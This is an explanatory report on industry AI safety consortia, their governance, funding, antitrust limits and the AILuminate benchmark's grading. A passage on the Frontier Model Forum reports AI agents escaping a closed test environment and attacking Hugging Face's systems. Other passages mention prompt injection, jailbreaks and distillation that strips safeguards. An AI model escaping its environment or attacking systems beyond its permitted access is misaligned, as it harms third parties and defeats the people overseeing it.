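# What industry consortia on AI safety do besides lobbying, and how to evaluate it

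## What AI safety consortia are and what they produce

An industry consortium is a standing body that several companies found, fund or largely staff to do shared work. In artificial intelligence (AI), some consortia focus on safety, which means trying to keep AI systems from causing harm, such as giving dangerous advice or helping someone attack a power grid. Competing companies have reasons to cooperate on safety, because few outsiders trust a test that a developer writes for its own product, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. So consortia publish tests, pass on warnings, pay for research and write guides. Most of this work is technical. The companies behind them also have money at stake in what the tests measure and what the guides recommend, so officials and buyers who want to rely on this work need a way to judge it.

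### Who sits in them

The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest example of a consortium run entirely by companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Member companies pay its fees and fill its board. The Forum deals with "frontier" AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. In *Our mission*, it emphasizes severe dangers such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. According to its 2024–2025 *Annual Report*, applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, that they have a record of safety work and that they intend to contribute. A university or a consumer group would fail the first criterion.

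Other consortia include members from outside industry. MLCommons grew in 2020 out of a project that compared the speed of machine-learning hardware. By 2024 it had more than 125 members, including companies and academics, and described its work as producing benchmarks, public datasets and best practices for the whole industry (MLCommons, 2024). Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It brings companies together with universities, civil-society groups and media organisations, largely to write guidance on responsible practice.

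Governments convene a third kind of body. Singapore launched the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 to develop open-source tools for testing AI. In *About the Foundation*, it describes itself as a not-for-profit and a wholly owned subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Companies still have a large say. According to TechNode Global, the seven founding "premier" members that guide the foundation's strategy were IMDA itself and six firms, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. TechNode Global later reported that membership had passed 120 and that Amazon Web Services and Dell had joined the premier tier.

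The UK's AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which began work in June 2026, only loosely fits the definition of an industry consortium. "Assurance" here means checking whether an AI system is safe and works as intended, and telling others the result. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had set out the plan for a consortium in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, and the professional body BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it for an initial year. No AI developer belongs to the core group, which consists of professional, standards, measurement and research bodies plus two independent experts. Industry takes part through an advisory group under techUK, a trade association. This report includes the consortium because it produces similar work to the others and can be compared with bodies where developers write the documents.

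The consortia's memberships overlap. Google and Microsoft each helped found the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, and are premier members of AI Verify. When several consortia endorse the same practice, they may agree partly because they share members.

### What they make

A non-lobbying output is something a consortium makes for others to use, rather than to influence a law or an official. There are six main kinds.

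- Safety benchmarks are fixed sets of prompts or tasks, with a scoring rule, that measure how often an AI system behaves unsafely. An example is AILuminate, with which MLCommons tests how models respond to potentially harmful prompts.
- Datasets are collections of examples that a consortium selects, cleans and releases so that others can train or test systems on them.
- Trust labels are marks or grades telling buyers or users that an AI product met stated criteria. A related idea is to certify people: techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), describes the UK consortium's first-year work as groundwork for a professional certification scheme, probably starting with AI auditors.
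- Information sharing means warnings that pass between companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers flaws in models, threats from attackers and newly discovered dangerous capabilities.
- Research funding pays outside scientists, and it includes priority setting, the decision about which risks and questions get the money. The Forum supports, and since 2025 has managed, the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool that AI companies and philanthropists set up together.
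- Practice guides and standards describe how to do something well. The AI Verify Foundation has a starter kit for testing generative AI applications, which EDB, Singapore's Economic Development Board, presents as voluntary guidelines for businesses. The UK consortium plans a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI.

These categories overlap. The AI Safety Fund paid for a benchmark, and a benchmark that reports its results as grades can also serve as a label. Evaluators usually do best to judge what the user receives. A company that runs the benchmark should judge it as a test, while a donor who wants to copy the fund should judge its choice of projects.

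### Separating outputs from advocacy

The Frontier Model Forum says that it does not lobby. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that this is the Forum's own policy. As a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues, it may legally lobby. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, neither testimony to a congressional committee nor a reply to an agency's published request for comment is a lobbying contact, so a body can do both and truthfully deny lobbying. The Forum's member companies employ their own lobbyists.

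This report uses "advocacy", a broader term than lobbying and a more useful one for judging a consortium. It covers any document addressed to lawmakers or officials that is meant to influence their decisions. An evaluator can classify a document by asking who is meant to act on it and what they are meant to do.

On 10 September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 30 documents under five headings, plus a separate list of news items.

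| Heading on the page | Documents | Main readers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue briefs | 18 | AI developers, deployers, security and safety specialists | Output |
| Technical reports | 5 | Developers that write or apply frontier AI frameworks | Output |
| Research updates | 1 | Specialists in nuclear security and AI | Output |
| Public comments | 5 | US government bodies | Advocacy |
| Public testimony | 1 | A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives | Advocacy |

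(A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards follow.)

By this count, outputs outnumber advocacy by 24 to 6. The pattern is stable over time, with two pieces of advocacy in each of 2024, 2025 and roughly the first eight months of 2026, against seven, eight and eight outputs. A later count will probably find a higher total, because the list keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum had 12 issue briefs on the page in October 2025, and the six added since all date from 2026. After the September count, the Forum released a draft scale for rating "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, as Tom's Hardware reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

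The ratio indicates that the Forum's published writing is mostly technical, but it does not show how the Forum uses its influence. One appearance before Congress may matter more than ten briefs, and conversations with officials do not appear on a publications page. The count also understates the Forum's work besides lobbying, because grants and the information-sharing agreement appear only as news items and the warnings that members exchange do not appear at all.

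Sorting the documents by heading is a first step, and reading them tests the result. The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 comment on the White House's planned AI Action Plan (*FMF Response*, 2025) is plain advocacy. In it, the Forum set out what "the U.S. should" fund, asked for continued support for national security testing, and urged closer coordination with foreign agencies that evaluate AI. A year later, the Forum answered a request from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), about the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. Much of *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) could have come from an engineering guide. For instance, it names prompt injection, a still unsolved weakness in language models that attackers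 can exploit to manipulate agents, including to make them reveal sensitive data. But it ends with recommendations on where NIST and CAISI should invest, so it belongs with advocacy, though of a mild sort, since the agency had asked for technical input on voluntary guidelines.

### When a technical brief turns up in testimony

A brief written for engineers can later be used as evidence in a submission to government. The Forum's work on agent security is a well-documented example. The Forum sent its comment on the subject to CAISI on 9 March 2026. On 3 June it published an issue brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), about the choices that developers, deployers and users of agents each have to make. The next day, Meserole (2026) cited that brief before the House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape*, along with an older brief and a technical report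 from the Forum.

Meserole told the subcommittee that he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", and he did not name a bill. He did say that policymakers should strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating entirely new ones, and that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets them share. Strengthening existing channels may well be the right advice, since trusted relationships take time to build, but it also suits his own organisation, which runs one of those channels.

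It makes sense to classify each document by its own purpose. The testimony is advocacy, but the brief is still an output, because a company that deploys agents can use it whether or not Congress holds a hearing. The brief's content is better evidence of its purpose than its publication one day before the testimony, since the Forum may have timed it for the hearing or may have been working on a topical subject anyway. A brief that gives an engineer nothing to do and only makes sense as support for a policy request is advocacy, regardless of its heading.

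A brief can be sound technical work and still reflect what the Forum's members wanted on the agenda. In February 2026 the Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's stronger model against the rival's terms of service. According to Meserole's notes, OpenAI had written to a House committee on a related theme that same month, and Anthropic published a post on distillation attacks the same day as the Forum's brief. In June Meserole told Congress that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail unless someone also dealt with distillation. The subject does matter for safety, because a copied model can inherit the original's capabilities without its safeguards. But distillation also lets competitors cheaply reproduce what the Forum's members spent heavily to build.

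Consortia also deliberately send technical material to government. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum told NIST that its comments on a planned AI testing standard drew on its members' expertise and on consensus from its own technical work. If an agency adopts such a consensus, a guide that companies wrote for themselves becomes an official benchmark for everyone. When the Forum launched, Fortune (2023) asked an expert named Fagan about industry influence, and he said policymakers are responsible for preventing undue influence, whatever kind of organisation offers the input. That division of responsibility seems fair, but it assumes that officials can tell a good technical brief from a self-serving one.

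### Quality, independence and effect

It helps to judge a consortium's output separately on its quality, independence and effect. Quality is how well the output does its stated technical job. Independence is how free decisions about the output are from the interests of the companies it concerns. Effect is the change in company conduct or in harm that would not have happened without the output.

An output can have an effect only if companies, buyers or authorities use it, which is called uptake. For example, the research group SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test with money from the AI Safety Fund. This benchmark has 322 questions, with images, on practical troubleshooting in virus research, and it measures whether an AI model could help someone through laboratory problems. The test is the output, and uptake occurs when a developer runs it before releasing a model. The test has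 an effect only if the score leads the developer to add a safeguard or delay a release, and the developer would not have done the same based on its in-house tests. This last condition is hard to check because nobody can observe what the developer would have done otherwise.

Consortia tend to report their outputs rather than what changes as a result. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report presents its technical series, more than $10 million in research funding and the information-sharing agreement as achievements, but it doesn't measure what any company did differently because of them. The report also calls the technical series the most comprehensive resource of its kind, which is the Forum's own claim about the quality of its work.

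A brief can have full uptake among the firms it describes without affecting them. The Forum published *Foundational Security Practices* in July 2024 to give, in the annual report's words, "a baseline understanding of how firms currently approach frontier AI security". If the description is accurate, the brief serves its purpose, but those firms already follow the practices it describes, so its uptake among them is complete on the day of publication and it has no effect on them. It could still affect others, such as a smaller developer that had no such practices and copied them.

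A consortium's independence and the quality of its advice are separate questions. Many of the people who know best how AI agents fail work for companies that sell them. The Forum drew on security experts from among its members for its June brief, which is a reason to expect competent advice. But the brief also notes that agent security involves trade-offs with usability and user friction, and companies that sell agents have a stake in how much friction customers accept. The UK consortium's core group has no such stake, but it starts further from the systems in question, and even an independent assessor can be wrong without access. One of the group's first tasks is to map the information that assurance providers need from the companies they assess.

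A strong effect on companies' conduct also doesn't show that an output is good. If large buyers all demanded a high score on a badly designed benchmark, developers would tune their systems to it, and users could end up no safer or even worse off. Low independence can increase uptake, because companies are more likely to follow a guide they wrote themselves than a stricter one written by outsiders. A funder who cares only about uptake would then favour the guide that requires the least of the companies that wrote it.

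Each question therefore needs different evidence. An evaluator can judge quality from the output itself, by checking a benchmark's scoring or trying to follow a guide. Independence depends chiefly on who can block the organisation's publications and who funds it. To judge effect, the evaluator has to compare what companies do now with what they did before the output existed, and with what similar companies did without it.

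## Checking who controls a consortium and who pays for it

A consortium's documents are better evidence of who controls and funds it than whether it calls itself nonprofit, collaborative or industry-supported, since it can use those words under almost any division of power. Bylaws set out who votes on what, the tax filing shows where the money came from, the annual report usually names the directors, and a working group's charter should state who approves its drafts. The table lists eight checks and the document that should contain the answer to each.

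| Check | Where to look | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Tax filing or company register | Another organisation may run the consortium as a project, so check that organisation instead |
| Admission rules | Bylaws, membership page | Members may decide case by case and can keep out a rival or a critic |
| Seats on the board | Bylaws for who appoints, annual report for names and employers | The largest funders probably appoint the directors |
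| Share of income from members | Tax filing, audited accounts | Members probably pay for nearly everything |
| Choice of projects | Working-group charter, annual report | Members and staff probably settle the agenda in private |
| Power to block publication | Working-group charter, publication policy | A large member can probably hold back or soften a document |
| Access to underlying data | Data policy, notes released with the output | Outsiders cannot repeat the work, perhaps for a security reason that the consortium could state |
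| Failure by a member | Bylaws, membership agreement | Membership probably lasts as long as the company pays |

These are starting assumptions, and an evaluator should write to the consortium before relying on them, because a young body may not have published its rules yet. A refusal to supply bylaws on request means more than a failure to publish them, since industry bodies in other fields put theirs online, even when the rules give corporate members a good deal of power. TPC, a consortium that benchmarks database systems, has articles in its *Bylaws v2.11.0* on how a membership ends, what records members may inspect and what the annual report covers. The Rust Foundation, which supports a programming language, lets each "platinum" member elect its own director, while "gold" members nominate candidates for an election. *Bylaws of Serial ATA International Organization*, the rules of the storage-technology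 body SATA-IO, give Intel, Dell and other named companies a board seat for as long as they remain members, and every company with a director pays extra dues.

### The Frontier Model Forum, check by check

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) business league, a legal form that US tax law reserves for organizations that promote their members' common business interest. A charity under section 501(c)(3), by contrast, has to serve the public. The Forum says its work provides public benefits, and it may well do so, since safer models are good for nearly everyone. The legal form matters when the members' interest and the public's diverge, because nobody outside the membership is then entitled to a say in the decision.

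The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires an applicant to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for evaluating those risks, and prove that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. The applicant must also support third-party evaluations and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. An outsider can verify several of these conditions. However, the page does not state who judges the evidence, and if the members do, they are deciding whether to admit a competitor. As of September 2026, the Forum had announced no new members since Amazon and Meta. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops frontier models, is not among the six members. The Forum may be keeping other developers out, but it is just as plausible that they don't want to join.

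The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, from December 2025, lists six directors, one per member. The directors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs. Microsoft's director is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director for AI and machine learning at its cloud division. None of the six titles includes safety research or security engineering.

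The Forum's first tax return, covering July 2023 to June 2024, shows how they joined the board. Siviq, a website that republishes US nonprofit filings, has a copy. The Forum stated that each voting member appoints one director and that nobody besides the board has to approve the board's decisions, so the companies exercise control through the people they appoint. The Forum also reported that four of its five voting directors were "independent", which could badly mislead a hurried reader. On this form, independence broadly means that the organisation itself does not pay the director or do business with them, so an employee of a member company easily qualifies. The fifth director, who did not qualify, was apparently the Forum's own executive director, Chris Meserole.

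Members' dues made up $2,000,000 of the $2,001,096 that the Forum took in, according to the return. The annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for FY2024 and $3 million for FY2025. Its FY2024 probably covers the same twelve months as the return, where the Forum called the year FY2023. Neither figure seems to include the AI Safety Fund. Dividing $2 million among the four founding members and $3 million among six members gives $500,000 per company in both cases. That suggests a flat fee, assuming that Amazon and Meta, which joined six weeks before the first year closed, started paying in the next one. A flat fee would count in the Forum's favour, since no member would buy more influence than another. But $500,000 is trivial to any of these companies and a sixth of the Forum's income, so a company that threatened to leave would have far more leverage than the sum implies. The three-year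 commitment weakens such a threat.

The annual report also charts how the Forum divides its spending. It spent 55% on programs, 42% on administration and 3% on development in what appears to be FY2024, and 61%, 35% and 4% in FY2025. A shift towards programs is to be expected as a new organisation finishes setting itself up. Multiplying these shares by revenue would overstate the dollars spent, because the Forum does not spend everything it receives. In the year covered by the tax return, it spent $1,026,420, about half its income, including $202,278 on legal fees and $165,105 on advertising. The remainder gave it a reserve that would cover nearly a year of spending at that level, which is useful protection for an organisation with so few funders.

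Other answers in the return are less reassuring. No accountant had audited or reviewed the accounts, and the Forum had no whistleblower policy. It did have a conflict-of-interest policy, under which certain people disclose financial interests and family ties. That policy is aimed at personal conflicts, but the obvious conflict on this board is that every company director works for a firm that the Forum's guidance concerns. When asked how it made its governing documents public, the Forum pointed to website pages on eligibility, governance and mandate, and said that it planned to do more. The Forum was in its first year and listed one employee on the form, so an evaluator should get the latest return before repeating these answers. The Forum reported no lobbying spending above the form's $2,000 threshold, which supports its account of itself.

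There is little evidence about who chooses projects. The Forum organises its work into streams on biology, cyber risks, AI security and frontier AI frameworks, but its annual report does not state who picked these subjects. Biosafety experts from outside the companies join the biology working group, so outsiders have some influence on the content. According to the tax return, each director spent about an hour a week on the Forum in the first year, so it is likely that staff and working groups shape most of the work and the board intervenes on what it cares about.

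The Forum's governance page also doesn't name anyone who approves a brief before release. The annual report hints that approval requires consensus, since it presents a May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds as "emerging industry consensus" and an earlier one on reporting test results as the preliminary thinking of member firms. If a brief does need consensus, each company has something close to a veto, and readers see only what all six could accept. Evaluators can look for a recommendation that at least one member does not yet follow. If a consortium has never published one, its briefs probably describe what members already do more than they guide them.

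The brief on reporting test results proposes three tiers for results from biological safety tests: public, shared only with trusted expert networks, and private. There is a good reason for some secrecy, since a detailed result could help someone build a weapon. But the companies that receive the scores also drafted the tiers, and unless someone independent has seen the withheld results, outsiders cannot tell whether they are dangerous or just embarrassing.

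The Forum's membership page covers admission but not review, suspension or expulsion. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a note by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI research model, escaped a closed test environment in July 2026, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 10 September, the Forum's publications page listed no document on the incident, though members may have discussed it privately. OpenAI, a member, would arguably still qualify for admission, since it paused some training afterwards and the criteria ask for a process that can delay a release, without limiting how often a company needs to use it.

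### MLCommons and the Partnership on AI

Both consortia have many members from outside the companies, so an evaluator cannot tell from the membership lists who controls them. The evaluator needs to know what the non-company members can decide.

MLCommons publishes biographies of its leaders, which at least show their commercial ties. Its board advisor Debojyoti Dutta, a founding member of MLCommons, leads AI solutions and engineering at Nutanix, a cloud-software company. According to a biography from CodeKind, where he is also a board member, David Kanter is a founder and board member of MLCommons and runs MLPerf, its hardware benchmark. Neither tie is damning, since a benchmarking body needs people who know the industry. But Kanter sits on the board that oversees his own programme, which makes the independence of the other directors more important.

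When a consortium grades products, the most important thing to check is whether companies can block publication of their results. An evaluator should ask whether a company with a poor result can delay it, amend it or withdraw its system before the result appears, and whether that company's staff vote on the scoring rules. This information should be in the benchmark's submission rules and the working-group charter. The bylaws should show which class of member elects the board, and the tax filing should show how much of the income comes from dues. MLCommons could do well on most of the eight checks and still have a serious problem if its rules let companies withdraw bad results.

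The Partnership on AI shows why an evaluator should not rely on a consortium's own history. Large technology companies started the Partnership, but in its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020), the founding executive director mentioned researchers, governments, industry, nonprofits and philanthropy, and wrote that "a subset of these very types of stakeholders" had started it. By October 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). The Partnership published its list of members but rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to a policy paper, so outsiders could not check whether the nonprofit majority had any influence on the text.

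### Why Access Now left

That majority was not enough to satisfy one of its own members, the digital rights organisation Access Now, which resigned in October 2020, about a year after joining. In its post on joining, *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, Access Now had looked forward to creating and enforcing accountability mechanisms for harms to human rights, and had called ethical principles only a first step.

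Access Now made two separate complaints in its letter. The first was that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that Access Now had not found the Partnership changing member companies' attitudes or getting them to consult civil society systematically. The second was that members' views differed so radically that the resulting documents were of no use for Access Now's own priorities, which included an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance.

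The complaint about facial recognition is weak evidence of company control. The members included the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International, which had led or supported bans, and Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known vendors. A body that works by consensus could hardly endorse a ban with those members, whoever sat on its board. Taking no position still favoured the vendors, because it did not hinder their sales. The complaint about company conduct is more serious, although it is based on one organisation's experience over a year.

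Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that the organisation had run programmes for only two years and that changing industry practice takes time. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most impact. As evidence of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft joining a challenge to detect deepfakes (fake media made with AI), and work on fairness and transparency that she thought had influenced how companies handled those problems internally. She declined to name the participants in the fairness and transparency work. Her point about time is reasonable, but nobody can check influence on unnamed companies, and a company that already wants better detection gives up little by joining a technical challenge.

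The executive director changed soon afterwards, and by February 2021 Finlay held the post in an acting capacity (Finlay, 2021, *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report*). The change is not evidence for or against the complaint. To check whether the complaint still holds, an evaluator would compare today's board and funding with those of 2020, see whether papers now name their contributors, and look for a published recommendation that went against a corporate member's interests.

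### Which decisions need insiders

Critics of member control argue that a body that depends on six companies for its income and its board cannot be expected to criticise any of them, so outsiders learn nothing from its approval of their conduct. They also argue that even an accurate report from it loses value, because readers have to wonder what it left out.

Defenders reply that only the companies have the knowledge and the access, which is largely true of the technical work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways competing developers could work together, such as testing each other's models, disclosing near-misses and pooling computing power for safety research. An outsider can do none of these without the companies' consent. Insiders can also tell whether a proposed safeguard would work at scale.

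The argument from expertise is weak for other decisions, because knowing how a model fails doesn't help anyone audit accounts, rule on a rival's application, name the contributors to a paper or decide whether a member has broken its commitments. On those matters an insider mostly adds a conflict of interest. The companies also filled the Forum's six board seats mostly with policy staff, rather than the safety researchers and security engineers one would expect if expertise justified company control. The engineers' knowledge presumably reaches the Forum through its working groups, and would still do so if the board had outside directors.

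It is harder to decide who should control publication and the choice of topics. Insiders can spot a hazard in a draft that an outsider would miss, so they need a right to object, perhaps before a reviewer who has no stake in the companies. They do not need a veto for other reasons. If a member disagrees with a passage, the consortium could print the dissent instead of deleting the passage. The companies can help choose topics because they know which capabilities are coming next, but they also know which questions would be awkward for them. The Partnership on AI, for example, had produced no research by 2020 on how AI concentrates power in technology companies, as Lyons confirmed to VentureBeat, though it had started an initiative on sharing prosperity.

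The best argument for member control is that companies might refuse to share secrets with a body they do not run, but nobody has tested this properly on frontier AI. The UK consortium, which has no AI developers in its core group, may provide some evidence. For now, it is sensible to trust a company-run body's technical descriptions more than its judgments about its own members.

### What competition law lets rivals agree

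A consortium may leave some things undone because antitrust law makes them legally risky for its members. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and regular meetings give competitors an obvious opportunity to make them. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, such as price fixing, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead identifies four concerns for AI developers: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging competitively sensitive information.

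Companies can share warnings about technical threats with fairly little antitrust risk. In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. The briefing calls the statement a useful model for AI but says it probably doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate on how fast they develop AI or when they release it.

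In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of frontier capabilities until safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight warns that such a commitment could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that the existing statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection. According to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within a week over an alleged pact to slow development. The post's byline credits ChatGPT, so the court filing would be a more reliable source.

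Officials have shown little support for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from challengers. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room under existing law than the debate suggests, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. Felstead takes the companies' worry more seriously, because fear of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation even when the fear is unfounded. Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance as early as 2024. Hardly anyone objects to sharing technical warnings. The dispute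 is over agreements among competitors to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to address in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

Competition law can explain why a consortium's members have made no binding promise to delay releases together, so an evaluator should not mark the consortium down for that alone. It is a much weaker excuse for gaps in governance, because it does not stop a consortium from publishing its bylaws, commissioning an audit or naming a paper's contributors. Expelling a member is more delicate, since shutting out a rival can harm competition, but clear written criteria make the decision easier to defend. When a consortium blames antitrust law for its inaction, the evaluator can ask whether it has used the DOJ's business-review process, in which companies describe a plan and the department says whether it would expect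 to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has said publicly that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting".

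## Judging a safety benchmark

A consortium with good bylaws can still publish a bad test, so anyone who wants to rely on a safety benchmark has to examine the benchmark itself, including how its prompts are worded and how its grades are calculated. AILuminate, from MLCommons, is a good one to practise on because it grades commercial chatbots by name and its makers have described it in detail, including many of its faults.

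MLCommons released a forerunner, v0.5, in 2024 and launched v1.0 that December. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the working group that developed it included technical experts from Google, Intel, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm, along with academics and civil society representatives. MLCommons labels its drafts v0.5, including a later jailbreak test and a Chinese version.

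### How a chatbot gets its grade

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The other two are sexual content and specialized advice, and a tester can drop either if it doesn't matter for the product.

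Each language has two sets of about 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 prompts per category in each set. Developers can practise on one set. MLCommons keeps the other secret and uses it for the official grade, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a chatbot to pass them without making it any safer. The prompts imitate two kinds of malicious or vulnerable users. "Naive" users ask for what they want outright, while "knowledgeable" ones try a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

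MLCommons sends the hidden prompts to the chatbot one at a time and records the answers. A group of language models, the ensemble, then labels each answer as violating or not violating a written standard. MLCommons built the ensemble from existing safety classifiers and general-purpose models, training some on human-labelled examples and giving others detailed instructions. It doesn't reveal which models it used, because a developer could install the same ones as a filter and get a perfect score. MLCommons considers a missed violation worse than a false alarm, so it tuned the ensemble to miss few violations, even though this means flagging many safe answers.

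A system's score is the percentage of its answers that the ensemble labels as violating. MLCommons divides it by a reference system's score, and the resulting ratio decides every grade except the top one. The reference score is the second-best benchmark score among "accessible" models, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table gives the cut-offs from the technical paper and the English results that MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* showed in September 2025.

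| Grade | Violating answers | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | None |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | More than 0.5 and less than 1.5 times | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, and Ministral 8B and Mistral Large with output moderation |
| Fair | From 1.5 to less than 3 times | Ministral 8B and Mistral Large without output moderation |
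| Poor | 3 times or more | OLMo 7B |

MLCommons included OLMo, an older open model from a nonprofit, as a control to show that the test is hard enough for a model to fail. Both of Mistral's models went up a grade with a filter on their output. A grade therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and a buyer needs to know whether the filter comes with the product.

### What "Good" permits

You can't tell much from a relative grade about how often a chatbot misbehaves. MLCommons' detailed report on GPT-4o mini, *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, lists the cut-offs for each hazard in percent. For indiscriminate weapons, "Good" covers violation rates from 12.2% to 36.6%, so a chatbot could earn that grade even if the ensemble judged a third of its answers on weapons to be violations. The cut-offs imply that the reference system itself had violation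 rates of about 24% on weapons and 11% on hate, its best category. Some of those violations must be false alarms, but the cut-offs don't show how many. MLCommons does warn on the results page that a "Good" system isn't free of risk.

Grades also depend heavily on the choice of reference model. Google's Gemma 2 9B received "Very Good", so it had at most half as many violations as the reference. It is small and open enough to count as accessible, so it was presumably one of the two best accessible models, and MLCommons used the other as the reference. If Gemma were the reference instead, a chatbot level with the current one would have at least twice the reference's violation rate and would fall from "Good" to "Fair" or lower. Ghosh and colleagues explain that their rule guarantees at least two accessible systems a grade of "Good" or better. That is a reasonable aim for a body that wants companies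 to take part, but it is a choice about how lenient to be, and a buyer may want a stricter standard.

The reference will also change. Ghosh and colleagues expect small models to improve, which would raise the standard for everyone. A chatbot could then drop a grade without having changed, and a "Good" would mean something different from one edition to the next. Anyone comparing two products should check that MLCommons graded them against the same reference.

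### When the ensemble is wrong

Ghosh and colleagues say the ensemble's mistakes are the largest source of error they have observed. A worked example shows how these mistakes affect a grade.

Suppose a chatbot answers 12,000 prompts and 1% of its answers violate the standard, giving 120 violations and 11,880 safe answers. If the ensemble misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, it catches 108 violations and adds about 238 false alarms. It therefore reports 346 violations, or 2.9% of answers, and more than two thirds of them are false alarms.

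If the reference system has a true violation rate of 3%, the ensemble catches 324 of its 360 violations and adds 233 false alarms, which gives a measured rate of 4.6%. The chatbot's true ratio to the reference is 0.33, which should earn it "Very Good", but its measured ratio is 0.62, so it gets "Good".

In general:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of violations missed) + (1 − true rate) × share of safe answers flagged

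Ghosh and colleagues argue that the ensemble has the same bias when it judges the reference, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. They are right about missed violations. If the ensemble misses 10% of the violations of both systems, both scores shrink in proportion and the ratio stays the same. But false alarms add nearly the same amount to both scores, which helps bad systems by pulling the ratio towards 1 and the grade towards "Good". With the same error rates, a chatbot with a true violation rate of 9% has three times the reference's violations and should be graded "Poor", but its measured ratio is 2.1, which is only "Fair".

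The damage depends on how large the false-alarm rate is compared with the reference's score. The true rates of 1% and 3% are illustrative, and the real reference scores around 18% in several categories. At that score, if the false-alarm rate were 2%, a chatbot with a third of the reference's true violations would have a measured ratio of 0.41 and keep its "Very Good". If the false-alarm rate were 10%, the ratio would be 0.70 and the chatbot would drop to "Good". Ghosh and colleagues call the ensemble's false-alarm rate high but don't give a number, so a buyer cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

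A longer test wouldn't fix the ensemble's mistakes, which moved the score in the example by 1.9 percentage points. With 12,000 prompts, chance moves a score of 2.9% by only about 0.3 points in either direction. Chance matters more for the grades on single hazards, which are based on 1,000 prompts each.

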